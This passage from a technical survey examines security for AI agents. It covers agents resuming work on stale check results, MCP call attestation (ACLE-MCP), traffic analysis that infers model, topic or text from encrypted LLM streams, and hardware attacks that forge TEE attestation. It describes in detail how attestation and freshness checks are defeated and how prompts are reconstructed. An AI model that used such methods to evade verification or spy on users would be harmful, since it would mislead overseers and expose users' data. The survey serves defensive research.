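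*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a check result going stale in the same way. An agent called Hermes removes malware from a code repository, scans the clean version and records a pass. A malicious add-on then causes an error, and the user restores the files from before the clean-up. The malware returns, but Hermes still has the passing result and releases the infected code. The scan result is genuine and may be only seconds old. Wu and colleagues also ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent frameworks. They found that recovery failures were common and that their pattern depended on which parts of the agent's state each framework restores.

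### Tying each call to a recent appraisal

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that addresses the gap between checking an MCP tool and using it. An OAuth token shows that A may use B's server, but not which program will answer. After A connects, B's operator could replace the payment program with an older version that has a known flaw. The design therefore requires a recent appraisal of that program for each protected call.

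1. A's host writes down the limits of the call, including the refund tool, order 81, a maximum of 120 dollars and the other services B may contact.
2. A verifier appraises evidence from the program that should handle the call, and signs a result with the time and an expiry time.
3. An issuer checks A's OAuth token, the limits and the appraisal. It then issues a lease, a short-lived permission tied to A's key, B's program and the limits.
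4. A sends the call with the lease and proof that it holds the key.
5. A gate in front of the refund tool checks the token, the lease, the proof, the age of the appraisal and the limits.
6. If everything passes, the refund tool runs. The gate marks a single-use lease as spent.

The last check comes immediately before the tool runs, which removes most of the gap left by an appraisal at connection time. However, B's company controls the gate, and the guarantee no longer applies if the company offers another route to the refund tool or an attacker takes over the gate.

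Ding and colleagues compared five modes on four ordinary tasks and six kinds of attack, such as calling the wrong tool or reusing a permission at a later step. They repeated each case ten times. The last column gives the time within which 95 percent of normal allowed requests finished (the 95th percentile).

| Mode | What it checks | Attacks blocked | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | The access token | 0% | 12.20 ms |
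| Attestation on connection | The token, and the program once at the start | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Stateful rules | Tool, arguments, order of calls and declared services | 83.3% | 11.06 ms |
| Capability only | A short-lived permission with limits, without a fresh appraisal | 66.7% | 11.57 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | All the checks at the gate | 100% | 15.34 ms |

All five modes completed every ordinary task. ACLE-MCP took 3.14 milliseconds (25.7 percent) longer than OAuth alone. Small differences in the last column mean little, because the stateful rules were faster than OAuth alone even though they check more.

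The comparison only weakly supports fresh appraisal, because most of these attacks misuse a permission rather than replace a program. The stateful rules blocked five of the six kinds of attack without any attestation. Ding and colleagues separated the effects better in a second experiment, where they removed one part of ACLE-MCP at a time and tested each version against 190 attack attempts.

| Part removed | Attacks blocked | What got through |
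|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | Nothing |
| Proof of the sender's key | 89.5% | Replayed tokens and leases passed to another client |
| Freshness checks | 89.5% | Check-to-use attacks and old appraisals |
| Limits on further services | 84.2% | Undeclared proxies and requests to internal services |
| Signed receipts | 78.9% | Missing, forged or mismatched receipts |
| Appraisal and the link to the program | 84.2% | Compromised, replaced or mismatched programs |

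Removing any one part let through the attacks it was meant to stop, so none was redundant in this test. The percentages depend on how many attacks of each kind the researchers wrote, so they don't rank the parts by importance.

### The window test

Ding and colleagues then kept every check in place and varied only the maximum age of an appraisal. The last column below is calculated by assuming that a busy program reuses each appraisal until it expires and then needs a new one.

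| Maximum age | Check-to-use attacks blocked | Appraisals needed per program |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 100% | Up to 20 a second |
| 500 ms | 60% | Up to 2 a second |
| 5,000 ms | 0% | Up to 1 every 5 seconds |

These figures depend heavily on the timing of the simulated attacks. The gate blocks an attack if the appraisal is older than the limit when the call arrives. The results therefore suggest that about 60 percent of the attacks waited longer than half a second and that none waited longer than 5 seconds, but the paper doesn't state the delays for this test. An attacker who replaces the program and gets a call through within 10 milliseconds of the appraisal would beat even the 50-millisecond limit.

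Ding and colleagues simulated the appraisal, OAuth and the proof of the sender's key in their main tests, and ran everything locally. In separate checks, the software accepted real OAuth tokens and verified signed measurements from a software version of a TPM, a chip that records what a computer has started. The researchers did not measure the speed of hardware attestation. The extra 3.14 milliseconds applies only if recent appraisals are already in memory. The experiments support the order of the checks and the need for an age limit, but they don't show that 50 milliseconds is practical.

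### Choosing a window

Real hardware often could not meet a 50-millisecond limit. Bodea and colleagues needed 8.3 seconds to attest Omega's platform and about 0.2 seconds to attest a single input and output. If the evidence's age counts from when the hardware signs it, network delay to a distant verifier could use up the whole 50 milliseconds.

Short windows also increase the verifier's workload. A company with 1,000 busy tool programs would need up to 20,000 appraisals a second with a 50-millisecond window, but only about three a second with a five-minute window. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, turning off appraisal reuse raised the number of verifier calls from 27 to 210 without blocking any more attacks. Response time rose by only 7.4 percent, but their verifier was simulated. Reusing appraisals is therefore worthwhile where the policy allows it.

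Outages also favor a longer window. ACLE-MCP refuses protected calls when it can't get an appraisal, so with a 50-millisecond window, refunds stop almost as soon as the verifier fails. With a five-minute window, a short fault might not interrupt B. Forough and colleagues point out that a cloud operator can delay the attestation service deliberately. A shorter window makes it easier for that operator to stop the agents from working.

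A single window for every call would therefore be a poor choice. Ding and colleagues let low-risk reads use OAuth alone, let medium-risk calls reuse an appraisal for a limited time, and require a newer appraisal and a shorter or single-use lease for high-risk calls. B could look up an order with an appraisal up to five minutes old but require a new one before it pays. B's operator could also cancel existing appraisals whenever it installs new software. That would help against accidents and outside intruders, but not against a dishonest operator.

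Long tasks need more than one check. The gate in ACLE-MCP examines a call before it starts, so it won't detect a program being replaced halfway through a 20-minute job. Splitting the job into smaller calls lets the gate check more often, and the step that moves money or publishes code can require a new appraisal. If Alice's approval expires before a long task ends, she will also have to approve again.

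Age is often a poor measure of whether a returned result is still valid. A test result from last week is still valid if the code and its dependencies haven't changed, while the scan in Wu and colleagues' attack was useless moments after Hermes ran it. For code, B can compare versions instead, as in the extension Ghosh designed. A result with no version to compare, such as an account balance, still needs a time limit or a new query just before B acts.

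## Traffic measurements: what encrypted agent messages reveal

Suppose every check so far succeeds. Agent A's request to payment service B is authentic, recent and encrypted, and both run the approved code. Whoever runs the office Wi-Fi or the internet connection can still see when each packet passes, which way it is going and how large it is. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express what TLS leaves visible as a formula:

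size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Here C is a small constant. This is how TLS normally works, not a flaw in its cryptography.

The survey by Forough and colleagues defines side channels mainly in terms of hardware, but network signals can expose the same secrets to an attacker with much less access. He only has to observe traffic somewhere along its route, not run a program on A's machine. A TEE doesn't stop him, because A's packets have to leave it.

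### From packets to a guess

The attacker analyzes a trace, which lists the time, size and direction of every packet in an exchange. A typical attack has four steps.

1. The attacker uses the same service as an ordinary customer, records many traces, and labels each with the model, topic or task behind it.
2. Software reduces each trace to a set of numbers, such as the average packet size, the typical gap between packets, and the number and size of bursts. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction.
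3. A classifier learns which numbers go with which label.
4. The attacker records the victim's traffic, and the classifier picks the most likely label.

Language models make traffic analysis easier. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services stream each token to the user as soon as it is ready. Longer tokens then produce larger packets, and the gaps between packets depend partly on the model.

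Most of the results below come from closed-world tests, in which every trace belongs to one of the labels the classifier has learned. A real observer also sees traffic that fits none of those labels.

### A benchmark of 60,000 exchanges

In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published the broadest set of measurements in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of 10 language models, for a total of 60,000 exchanges. The prompts fell into six categories, including code generation, mathematics and summaries. A second dataset contains the traffic of agent teams working on ten kinds of task.

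The paper reports two sets of headline figures. For the first two rows of the table, the classifier was tested on prompts that were not in its training data.

| What the observer guesses | Random guessing | Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, out of 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Prompt category, out of 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Team's task, out of 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3–86.0% |

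The figures for models and tasks are balanced accuracy, the share of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged across classes. The abstract counts 2,838 runs in the team dataset, but the methods section counts 4,070 successful runs, of which 3,970 had a valid traffic recording. Even without the failed recordings, the counts differ by 1,132 runs, which Pouryousef and colleagues don't explain. Since the accuracies also differ between the same parts of the paper, the abstract probably describes a different version of the data or the analysis. The results section's figures are safer to use because it shows how they were obtained.

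Burst statistics alone were enough to identify the model 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for timing alone and 30.2 percent for total volume and direction. Part of this fingerprint seems to be superficial. The smallest burst in a response hardly varied within a model, and the ten models had eight different values for it. Pouryousef and colleagues think the serving software may add a record whose size depends on the model. If that record contains something like the model's name, a provider could remove this clue with a few bytes of padding.

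Leong found that models differ widely in how readily they follow forged instructions, so an attacker can benefit from knowing which model receives them.

Prompt categories were harder to guess. The length of the request alone gave 51.7 percent accuracy, because the median request was 1,388 bytes in one category and under 80 in another. Pouryousef and colleagues treated request length as a shortcut and repeated the test with only the responses, which gave the 67.4 percent accuracy. Each category had only ten prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate the guesses would be on the variety of requests that real users send.

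Two simple countermeasures helped somewhat. Adding instructions around each prompt lowered model identification from 93.2 to 69.5 percent, and changing the model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) lowered it to between 75.0 and 88.8 percent. Both tests used fingerprints learned under the original settings, so these reductions may not last if an attacker knows about the change and collects new training traces.

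### Teams of agents, and one visible member

In the team experiments, two to five agents worked together on tasks such as bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. They either all talked to one another (the graph arrangement) or communicated through a central planner (the star arrangement). The observer saw only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their language model.

Hiding some of the agents didn't hide the task.

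| What the observer has | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's traffic | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic of up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| All agents, without packet sizes or data volumes | 54.0% | 58.7% |

The last row shows what might still leak through a defence that pads messages perfectly. The timing of calls and pauses was enough to pick the right task out of ten more than half the time. But the fingerprint depends on how the team is organised. A classifier trained on one arrangement and tested on the other got 52 percent right, compared with 83 percent when the arrangement stayed the same.

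Several of these laboratory conditions favour the attacker, who knows all ten possible tasks, has labelled examples of each, and can tell exactly where one run ends and the next begins. Every agent used the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. That isolates the effect of the task, but a real team of agents might mix models and carry other traffic over the same connections. The researchers also recorded the traffic at a proxy on their own server, so it never crossed a busy network.

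The observer could not see messages between the agents, however, so the benchmark measures only the traffic between agents and their model. Someone who could also see the messages between agents would have more information, but how much more is unknown.

### Recognising an agent on a live service

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested single agents on a commercial service. Their attack, AgentPrint, targets GPTs, the customised agents that people build on ChatGPT. All GPTs share one web address, so an observer can't tell a medical agent from a tattoo-design agent by the destination.

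AgentPrint divides each trace into 1,800 time slots, counts the packets and bytes in each direction, and gives the counts to a neural network. The tools an agent uses leave visible patterns in the traffic. An agent that generates an image sends some text, pauses, and then produces a large burst of data. The neural network distinguished five such behaviours with 94.1 percent accuracy.

It also recognised which of 50 popular agents a person was using, with 86.7 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.866 over a dataset of 7,311 traces. F1 combines precision (the share of identifications that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found). When the test included agents outside the monitored 50, the median F1 score stayed above 0.80. But the researchers wrote their prompts to trigger each agent's special functions. A user who asks a medical agent about the weather gets ordinary text,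 much like any other agent's.

A list of the agents someone uses over weeks can reveal more about that person. For occupations in which language models are most useful, AgentPrint used simulated lists to guess a user's occupation from 12 groups, and the correct one was among its top three guesses 73.9 percent of the time. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1 percent. Those participants supplied their agent preferences, and nobody intercepted their traffic over time, so the second figure tests only the inference from agents to occupations, not the full attack.

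### Spotting one topic among thousands

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive subject. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed the traffic with traffic from 11,716 unrelated questions. They repeated this for 28 commercial models and trained three kinds of classifier on packet sizes and timing.

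They measured the attack's success by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect attack scores 100 percent, and they put random guessing at 50 percent. They report that 17 models exceeded 98 percent, but their table shows 12 above 98 and 17 above 97. Amazon's Nova Lite was the most resistant, at 71.2 percent.

McDonald and Bar Or's most alarming claim is about large-scale surveillance, and they acknowledge that it is a projection. If one conversation in 10,001 is about money laundering, they project that the attack would find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations on 17 of the models with no false alarms. Their percentages fit a test with about 2,300 unrelated questions, since one false alarm among 2,300 would give the 10.5 percent precision that several models have at 50 percent recall. Zero false alarms in 2,300 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to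 13 in 10,000. The observer could then face 13 false alarms for every money-laundering conversation that exists, and would still miss most of those conversations.

All the attack results predate the providers' fixes. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, and by November OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed defences. Some other providers declined or never replied.

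### Reconstructing the conversation

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) moved from inferring topics to recovering text. Their attack uses the length of each token or group of tokens and the number of tokens that arrive together. That number varies because some models draft several tokens at once and keep only those that pass a check.

NetEcho first finds recorded conversations whose traces resemble the victim's. A language model on the attacker's machine then writes a response whose tokens must match the observed lengths, and a second model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends that guess to the real service, compares the new trace with the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times. Recovering 1,200 conversations took about $55 in fees and 150 hours of GPU time.

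The researchers report an average success rate of 95 percent, but they count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50 percent similar to the original. That threshold is easy to meet on their medical data, where the retrieved examples scored 0.86 for similarity of meaning to the victim's response and 0.94 to the prompt before NetEcho had reconstructed anything. Character-by-character similarity is a harder test. For medical responses from a chatbot built on GPT-4o, it rose from 0.32 to 0.85, so NetEcho did recover text. When the attacker watched the GPT-4o programming interface directly, it rose only to 0.47.

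OpenAI's interface put about two tokens in each packet, which obscured the length of each token. The chatbot then passed them on to its user one at a time, so their individual lengths were visible on the second connection. With ten medical topics to choose from, the observer named the right one 73 percent of the time on the first connection and 92 percent on the second. Similarly, if B pads its replies to A, but A streams them to Alice without padding, the padding protects only the connection between B and A.

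Network noise doesn't reliably protect the victim. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues simulated losing and reordering 10 percent of packets, the attack's accuracy at identifying topics in the medical data stayed at 97.6 percent for DeepSeek's chatbot but fell to 16.3 percent for the GPT-4o chatbot.

### Padding

Padding adds meaningless bytes to a message to hide its true length. Suppose a refund requires three requests from A, of 310, 870 and 640 bytes. The table shows what an observer sees if A pads each one to the next multiple of a fixed size.

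| Round up to a multiple of | Look up order | Fetch approval | Order payment | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 310 | 870 | 640 | 0% |
| 32 bytes | 320 | 896 | 640 | 2% |
| 512 bytes | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 41% |
| 1,024 bytes | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 69% |

Zhang, Deng and colleagues give rounding to 32 bytes as an example of what providers do. This can obscure the length of a single word, but it doesn't help with whole requests like these. Rounding to 1,024 bytes makes all three look the same, but the observer can still count them. A customer who only asks about an order causes one request, while a refund causes three, perhaps with a two-minute pause while Alice decides.

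Some providers add a random amount of padding instead. This works poorly for agents because they repeatedly send the same kinds of message. Random padding of 0 to 31 bytes adds an uncertainty of about 9 bytes (one standard deviation) to the length of a single message. An observer who can group 100 messages of the same kind and average their lengths reduces that uncertainty to about 1 byte.

The effect of padding depends on what other information leaks. In NetEcho's tests, removing the length clue would cut accuracy on medical topics from 92 to 11 percent for the GPT-4o chatbot, close to guessing. For DeepSeek's chatbot, accuracy would fall only from 98 to 73 percent, because the number of tokens arriving together still revealed the topic.

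### Batching, delay and cover traffic

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect. They tested padding on live traffic and simulated the other two on recorded traces.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes with every token |
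| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later and in jumps |
| Injected fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested. However, it delays output, since the first token of a batch has to wait for the other four. With the typical gaps between tokens in Pouryousef and colleagues' data, 19 to 52 milliseconds, that wait would be roughly 80 to 210 milliseconds.

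People notice when text arrives in jumps, but this often makes no difference to an agent. If A can't act on a reply until it is complete, the model might as well send the whole reply at once, which would remove the token-by-token pattern with little downside. An observer could still measure the total size and duration, but total response size alone identified only 23 percent of models in the September benchmark.

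Cover traffic, or fake packets, has to be plentiful to work. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' simulation with legal topics on DeepSeek's interface, the observer was still 94 percent accurate with one fake packet for every five real ones. Accuracy fell to 24 percent with one for every two, and to 12 percent with equal numbers. The GPT-4o chatbot needed more cover traffic, as the observer was still 90 percent accurate with one fake packet for every two real ones and 39 percent accurate with equal numbers.

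The strongest option combines all of these. A sends packets of one size at a fixed rate, even when idle, so that an observer can't tell when it is working. Real messages wait for the next slot. One 1,024-byte packet every second comes to about 88 megabytes a day and delays each short message by half a second on average. That is practical for two companies that exchange refunds all day, but not for an agent that contacts hundreds of strangers or streams long documents.

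### Proofs and checks that show up in the traffic

The defences in earlier sections also affect traffic, and their published message sizes suggest two possible leaks, though these are inferences rather than measured attacks. Messages in Ghosh's protocol grow with each proven claim, so an observer could get some indication from their length of how much A had to prove. Prakash's tokens grow with each delegation, which might let an observer count the agents in the chain. Padding every message to 12 kilobytes, about the size of one with three proven claims, would hide both, but would make messages that contain only a grant about six times as large.

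Freshness checks can reveal timing in the same way. If B asks for a new appraisal only before it pays, an observer who sees a short exchange with the verifier's address can infer that a payment is about to happen. B could request appraisals on a fixed schedule instead, but the verifier would have more work, and the latest appraisal might be too old when B needs to pay.

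## Hardware attacks on TEEs and attestation keys

A network observer sees only the packets that leave agent A's machine, but whoever runs that machine, or rents another part of it, can also watch the hardware while A works. A TEE stops them from reading A's memory directly, but A still shares caches, memory modules and other parts with software outside the TEE. Some attacks on these shared parts recover a customer's text, and others recover the key that signs the attestation evidence, which lets an attacker imitate any agent whose peers rely on that evidence.

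### Signals from inside a TEE

Processors divide memory into pages, usually 4 kilobytes each. The hypervisor can make a page temporarily unavailable. When A's program next needs that page, the processor stops the program and reports a page fault. If A's refund code and its order lookup are on different pages, the faults show which of the two A is running, even though the pages' contents stay encrypted.

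An attacker can get finer detail from caches. A cache is a small memory that holds recently used data, typically in 64-byte pieces. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so an attacker who shares the cache with A can time his own reads and work out which pieces A has used.

Processors also save time through speculative execution. They predict which instructions come next and run them before checking whether the program is allowed to. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it accessed can leave a trace in the cache. An attacker can sometimes make the processor access protected data this way and then infer the data from the trace.

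The memory bus is the set of wires between the processor and the memory modules. Data from the TEE crosses it only as ciphertext, but someone who attaches a device to the bus can see when the same ciphertext appears twice, or interfere with the traffic.

In 2015, Yuanzhong Xu, Weidong Cui and Marcus Peinado used page faults to recover text documents and the outlines of images from shielded programs. They called this a controlled-channel attack, because the attacker controls the operating system that handles the faults. Foreshadow, published by Jo Van Bulck and colleagues in 2018, used speculative execution to read SGX enclaves and extract Intel's attestation keys. Intel responded with processor updates, but *SGAxe* describes a later attack that again obtained the attestation key, by recovering the key that Intel's signing enclave uses to encrypt its stored data. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain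 Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) explains that such attacks recur because many of them exploit features that make modern processors fast, and so affect almost every TEE product.

### TEE.fail and deterministic encryption

The TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, requires physical access to the server. The attacker inserts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also controls the operating system and can use it to route the target data through that module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* (2026) that they spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts, and that a hobbyist could do the same.

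The attack works because the memory encryption in current server TEEs is deterministic:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The formula includes no value that changes with every write, so if A's program writes "approved" to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice. An observer who has worked out what one ciphertext stands for can recognise it when it recurs. Older SGX processors for personal computers prevented this by mixing in a value that changed with every write, but they protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte.

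Repeated ciphertexts are enough to steal a signing key. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the signer picks a random number k for each signature and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here h is the message's hash, d is the private key and n is a public constant. The value r depends on k, and r and s together form the signature. Anyone who learns k can solve the equation for the private key:

d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

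To compute r, the program selects entries from a table according to the bits of k. The researchers could not read the entries, but they could tell which one the program had selected by matching ciphertexts, which let them recover k a few bits at a time. On Intel hardware, they needed to observe only one signing operation.

Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX evidence on a machine. The machine they attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier would have found no missing security updates. They tested a fifth-generation Xeon processor, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6 as platforms to which the research extends.

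The results for AMD are narrower. On a Zen 5 processor, the researchers extracted signing keys from the cryptographic library OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine. The feature AMD had added to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor doesn't hide it from a device on the bus. Siddique writes that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both Intel and AMD systems, but Chuang and colleagues report this only for Intel.

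With forged Intel evidence, they could present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and run the work without any TEE protection, so they did not need to break NVIDIA's graphics processors either.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

In WireTap, the same group had already attacked SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. A separate team led by KU Leuven built Battering RAM, and in September 2026 a team with some of the same members published DDRop.

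| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Reported cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Watches encrypted data | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; also breaks SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Watches encrypted data | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; other signing keys on AMD |
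| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards selected writes | Under $200 | Forged TDX measurement |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of WireTap, and KU Leuven gives the cost of Battering RAM. WireTap and TEE.fail are passive, so they depend on repeated ciphertexts. Battering RAM is active. Its device can redirect a protected address to memory that the attacker can also reach through another address, which lets the attacker copy or replace ciphertext. A start-up check doesn't reveal the second address, because the device can create it after the check.

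De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues explain in *DDRop* (2026) that current server TEEs encrypt memory but don't check that it is up to date. If the device discards a write, the processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The attack needs neither readable patterns nor a second address. It does to working memory what the rollback attack described earlier did to payment service B's disk.

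On Intel TDX, the researchers used discarded writes to gain control of the tables that decide which memory a virtual machine can reach. They then replaced the stored measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one, and the genuine hardware signed the false measurement. DDRop can therefore produce false evidence without extracting a key.

They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, and they could restore the original state afterwards. TDX's stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, would prevent this attack on other people's virtual machines, but an attacker could still forge his own machine's measurement, which is the more serious problem for B. The effect on AMD was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing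 defenses*.

### Attacks that need only software

A cloud operator may not need to open the server to attack a TEE. Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, targets the part of an AMD processor that routes data between its components. The motherboard's firmware configures much of this routing at start-up. *Fabricked* (2026) explains that a wrong configuration could discard the security processor's writes to memory, the same effect DDRop achieves with a circuit board. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a malicious host could read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100 percent success rate. AMD has issued firmware updates.

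StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, is a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. It lets the host change a protected program's stack pointer, so that the program runs the wrong code or uses the wrong data. The host has to run code on the same processor core at the same time as the victim. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that one faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key. AMD rates the flaw as medium severity and released most of its updates before the disclosure.

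These attacks weaken the argument that a data centre's physical security is enough protection, because that security stops an attacker from installing an interposer but not from attacking through a compromised hypervisor.

### A refund requested by code that never ran

Suppose B pays refunds only to the reviewed version of agent A and recognises A by attestation alone. An attacker M, who has never touched A's machine, has bought a server and extracted its attestation key.

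1. M connects to B from an ordinary computer, and B sends a nonce.
2. M writes evidence that contains A's measurement, the new nonce and a value that ties the evidence to this connection.
3. M signs the evidence with keys that the extracted key vouches for.
4. B checks the signature, the measurement, the nonce and the tie to the connection, and finds no fault.
5. M asks for a refund of 120 dollars on order 81, and B pays.

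A signature over the nonce proves only that the holder of the key signed after B sent the nonce. Normally the holder is a processor that measures its software correctly, but here it is M, who can answer a new nonce every second. A 50-millisecond limit on the age of evidence would fail for the same reason. Channel binding detects evidence relayed from another connection, but it doesn't help here because M is at the other end of B's connection and writes the evidence to match it.

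Authenticity fails because B wrongly believes it is dealing with A. Provenance also fails if B or an auditor relies on records that carry this attestation evidence. M can report that approved code, an approved model and an approved adapter handled the request when none of them ran, and the report would contain the hashes an auditor expects. The formal proofs for such systems remain correct, but they assume that the hardware produces accurate reports and that its keys stay secret.

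Some checks still work because they rely on other keys. If B also requires an ordinary certificate for A, M needs that certificate's private key. If B requires a grant that records Alice's approval and is signed with a key B already knows, M can't forge the grant. But if the signer runs in a TEE and B accepts any signing key that comes with valid attestation evidence, M can fake both the signer and Alice's approval.

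### Leaks from language models

An attacker can often learn what Alice wrote without a key, because a language model's software handles text in recognisable ways. Before the model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a large table and replaces it with a number. The word determines which parts of the table the program accesses. The table is usually public, so an attacker who can observe these accesses can translate them back into words.

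Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues did this in *TDXRay* (2026), against models inside confidential virtual machines on Intel TDX. Their software runs on the host and uses page faults to locate the tokenizer's activity roughly in memory, and cache signals to narrow the location to 64 bytes. A graphics processor with its own TEE offers no protection, because the tokenizer runs on the main processor before the model starts. The attack affected all three Xeon generations they tested.

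A model's output can leak in the same way. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues recovered generated text by watching the cache while software converted the model's numbers back into words. *I Know What You Said* (2025) attacked llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The recovered outputs were on average 94.8 percent similar to the originals, and the recovered inputs 82.7 percent, measured by how many characters would have to change. Neither study attacked a TEE, but both exploited steps that also occur when a model runs inside one.

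Response times can leak prompts when customers share a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A prompt that begins like another customer's recent prompt gets a faster answer. *Spill The Beans* (2025) summarises experiments in which researchers used this difference to reconstruct private prompts and system instructions. Putting the whole service in a TEE wouldn't hide the difference, because an ordinary customer can measure it from outside. Giving each customer a separate cache would remove the signal between customers, but the service would have to repeat some work.

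LeftoverLocals, disclosed in 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's local memory, a small work area. Some processors didn't clear this memory between programs. The attack involved neither timing nor a TEE. It also didn't depend on the key-value cache in particular, though Forough and colleagues describe the leftover data as key-value cache contents from which an attacker could reconstruct a whole conversation.

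Another group of attacks targets models that run only partly in a TEE. A model's owner may want to run it on someone else's hardware without revealing its weights, but a TEE on the main processor is too slow for the whole model. In many designs the TEE therefore disguises the data and leaves the heavy calculation to an unprotected graphics processor. In simplified form, the TEE adds random noise r to an input x, and the graphics processor multiplies the sum by the weights W:

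W(x + r) = Wx + Wr

The TEE subtracts Wr to get the answer. Computing Wr for new noise each time would take as much work as computing Wx, so some designs prepare K noise vectors in advance and combine them in a new way for each request. Every combination lies in the same K-dimensional space. If an attacker submits the same input repeatedly, the differences between the disguised versions consist only of noise. With enough of these differences, the attacker can work out that space and remove most of the disguise from any later input.

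*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026) attacks this kind of shortcut. Its attacks first find K, then target the secrecy of the model and the checks meant to show that the graphics processor calculated correctly. The researchers timed the protected operations on real SGX hardware but simulated the data for the attack on the checks. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026) reduces many published designs to a common form and attacks that form. The attack recovered the hidden structure and produced close copies of the protected models. This is stronger evidence against lightweight obfuscation in general than an attack on one product, but it doesn't apply to models that run entirely inside a TEE.

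### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD argue that physical attacks are outside what their products promise to stop, though they don't dispute that the interposers work. Intel says that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. It had published this limit in 2021, and it declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that it plans no fix for TEE.fail. Both companies expect data centre operators to keep attackers away from the machines.

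The critics reply that many customers use a TEE because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues give examples from blockchain networks, where anybody can join with a machine at home if it passes attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that even in a large data centre, a technician could install a device during a brief visit, a supplier could add it before delivery, or a government could compel access. Once the device is installed, the attacker can do the rest through software.

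The threat model of Forough and colleagues, described earlier, mixes the two views. It treats the infrastructure operator as an adversary but excludes invasive physical attacks, even though an operator who can configure the hardware usually has physical access to it as well.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears remote intruders or other customers, but it is much less helpful to B. Even if A's owner chooses a well-guarded data centre, M can extract a key from his own server. As long as B accepts evidence from any genuine Intel machine, that evidence is only as reliable as the least secure of those machines. Agents that deal with strangers therefore have more in common with the blockchain networks than with a company that checks its own rented servers.

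### Which repairs help

Firmware and microcode updates protect against many software attacks, including StackWarp and Fabricked. Attestation evidence contains the firmware version, so B can refuse machines without the update. The interposer attacks are harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for stronger hardware unrealistic, partly because the older encryption with changing values was slow.

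Even the firmware version in the evidence can be false. AMD derives the signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version v, roughly as

key(v) = F(secret, v)

Each firmware version has its own attestation key, so someone who steals an old key can't use it to prove that a machine runs newer firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract the secret that these keys are derived from on AMD's Milan generation of server processors. Someone who has that secret can compute the key for every version, including later ones. B would then receive correctly signed evidence of an update that the machine never installed.

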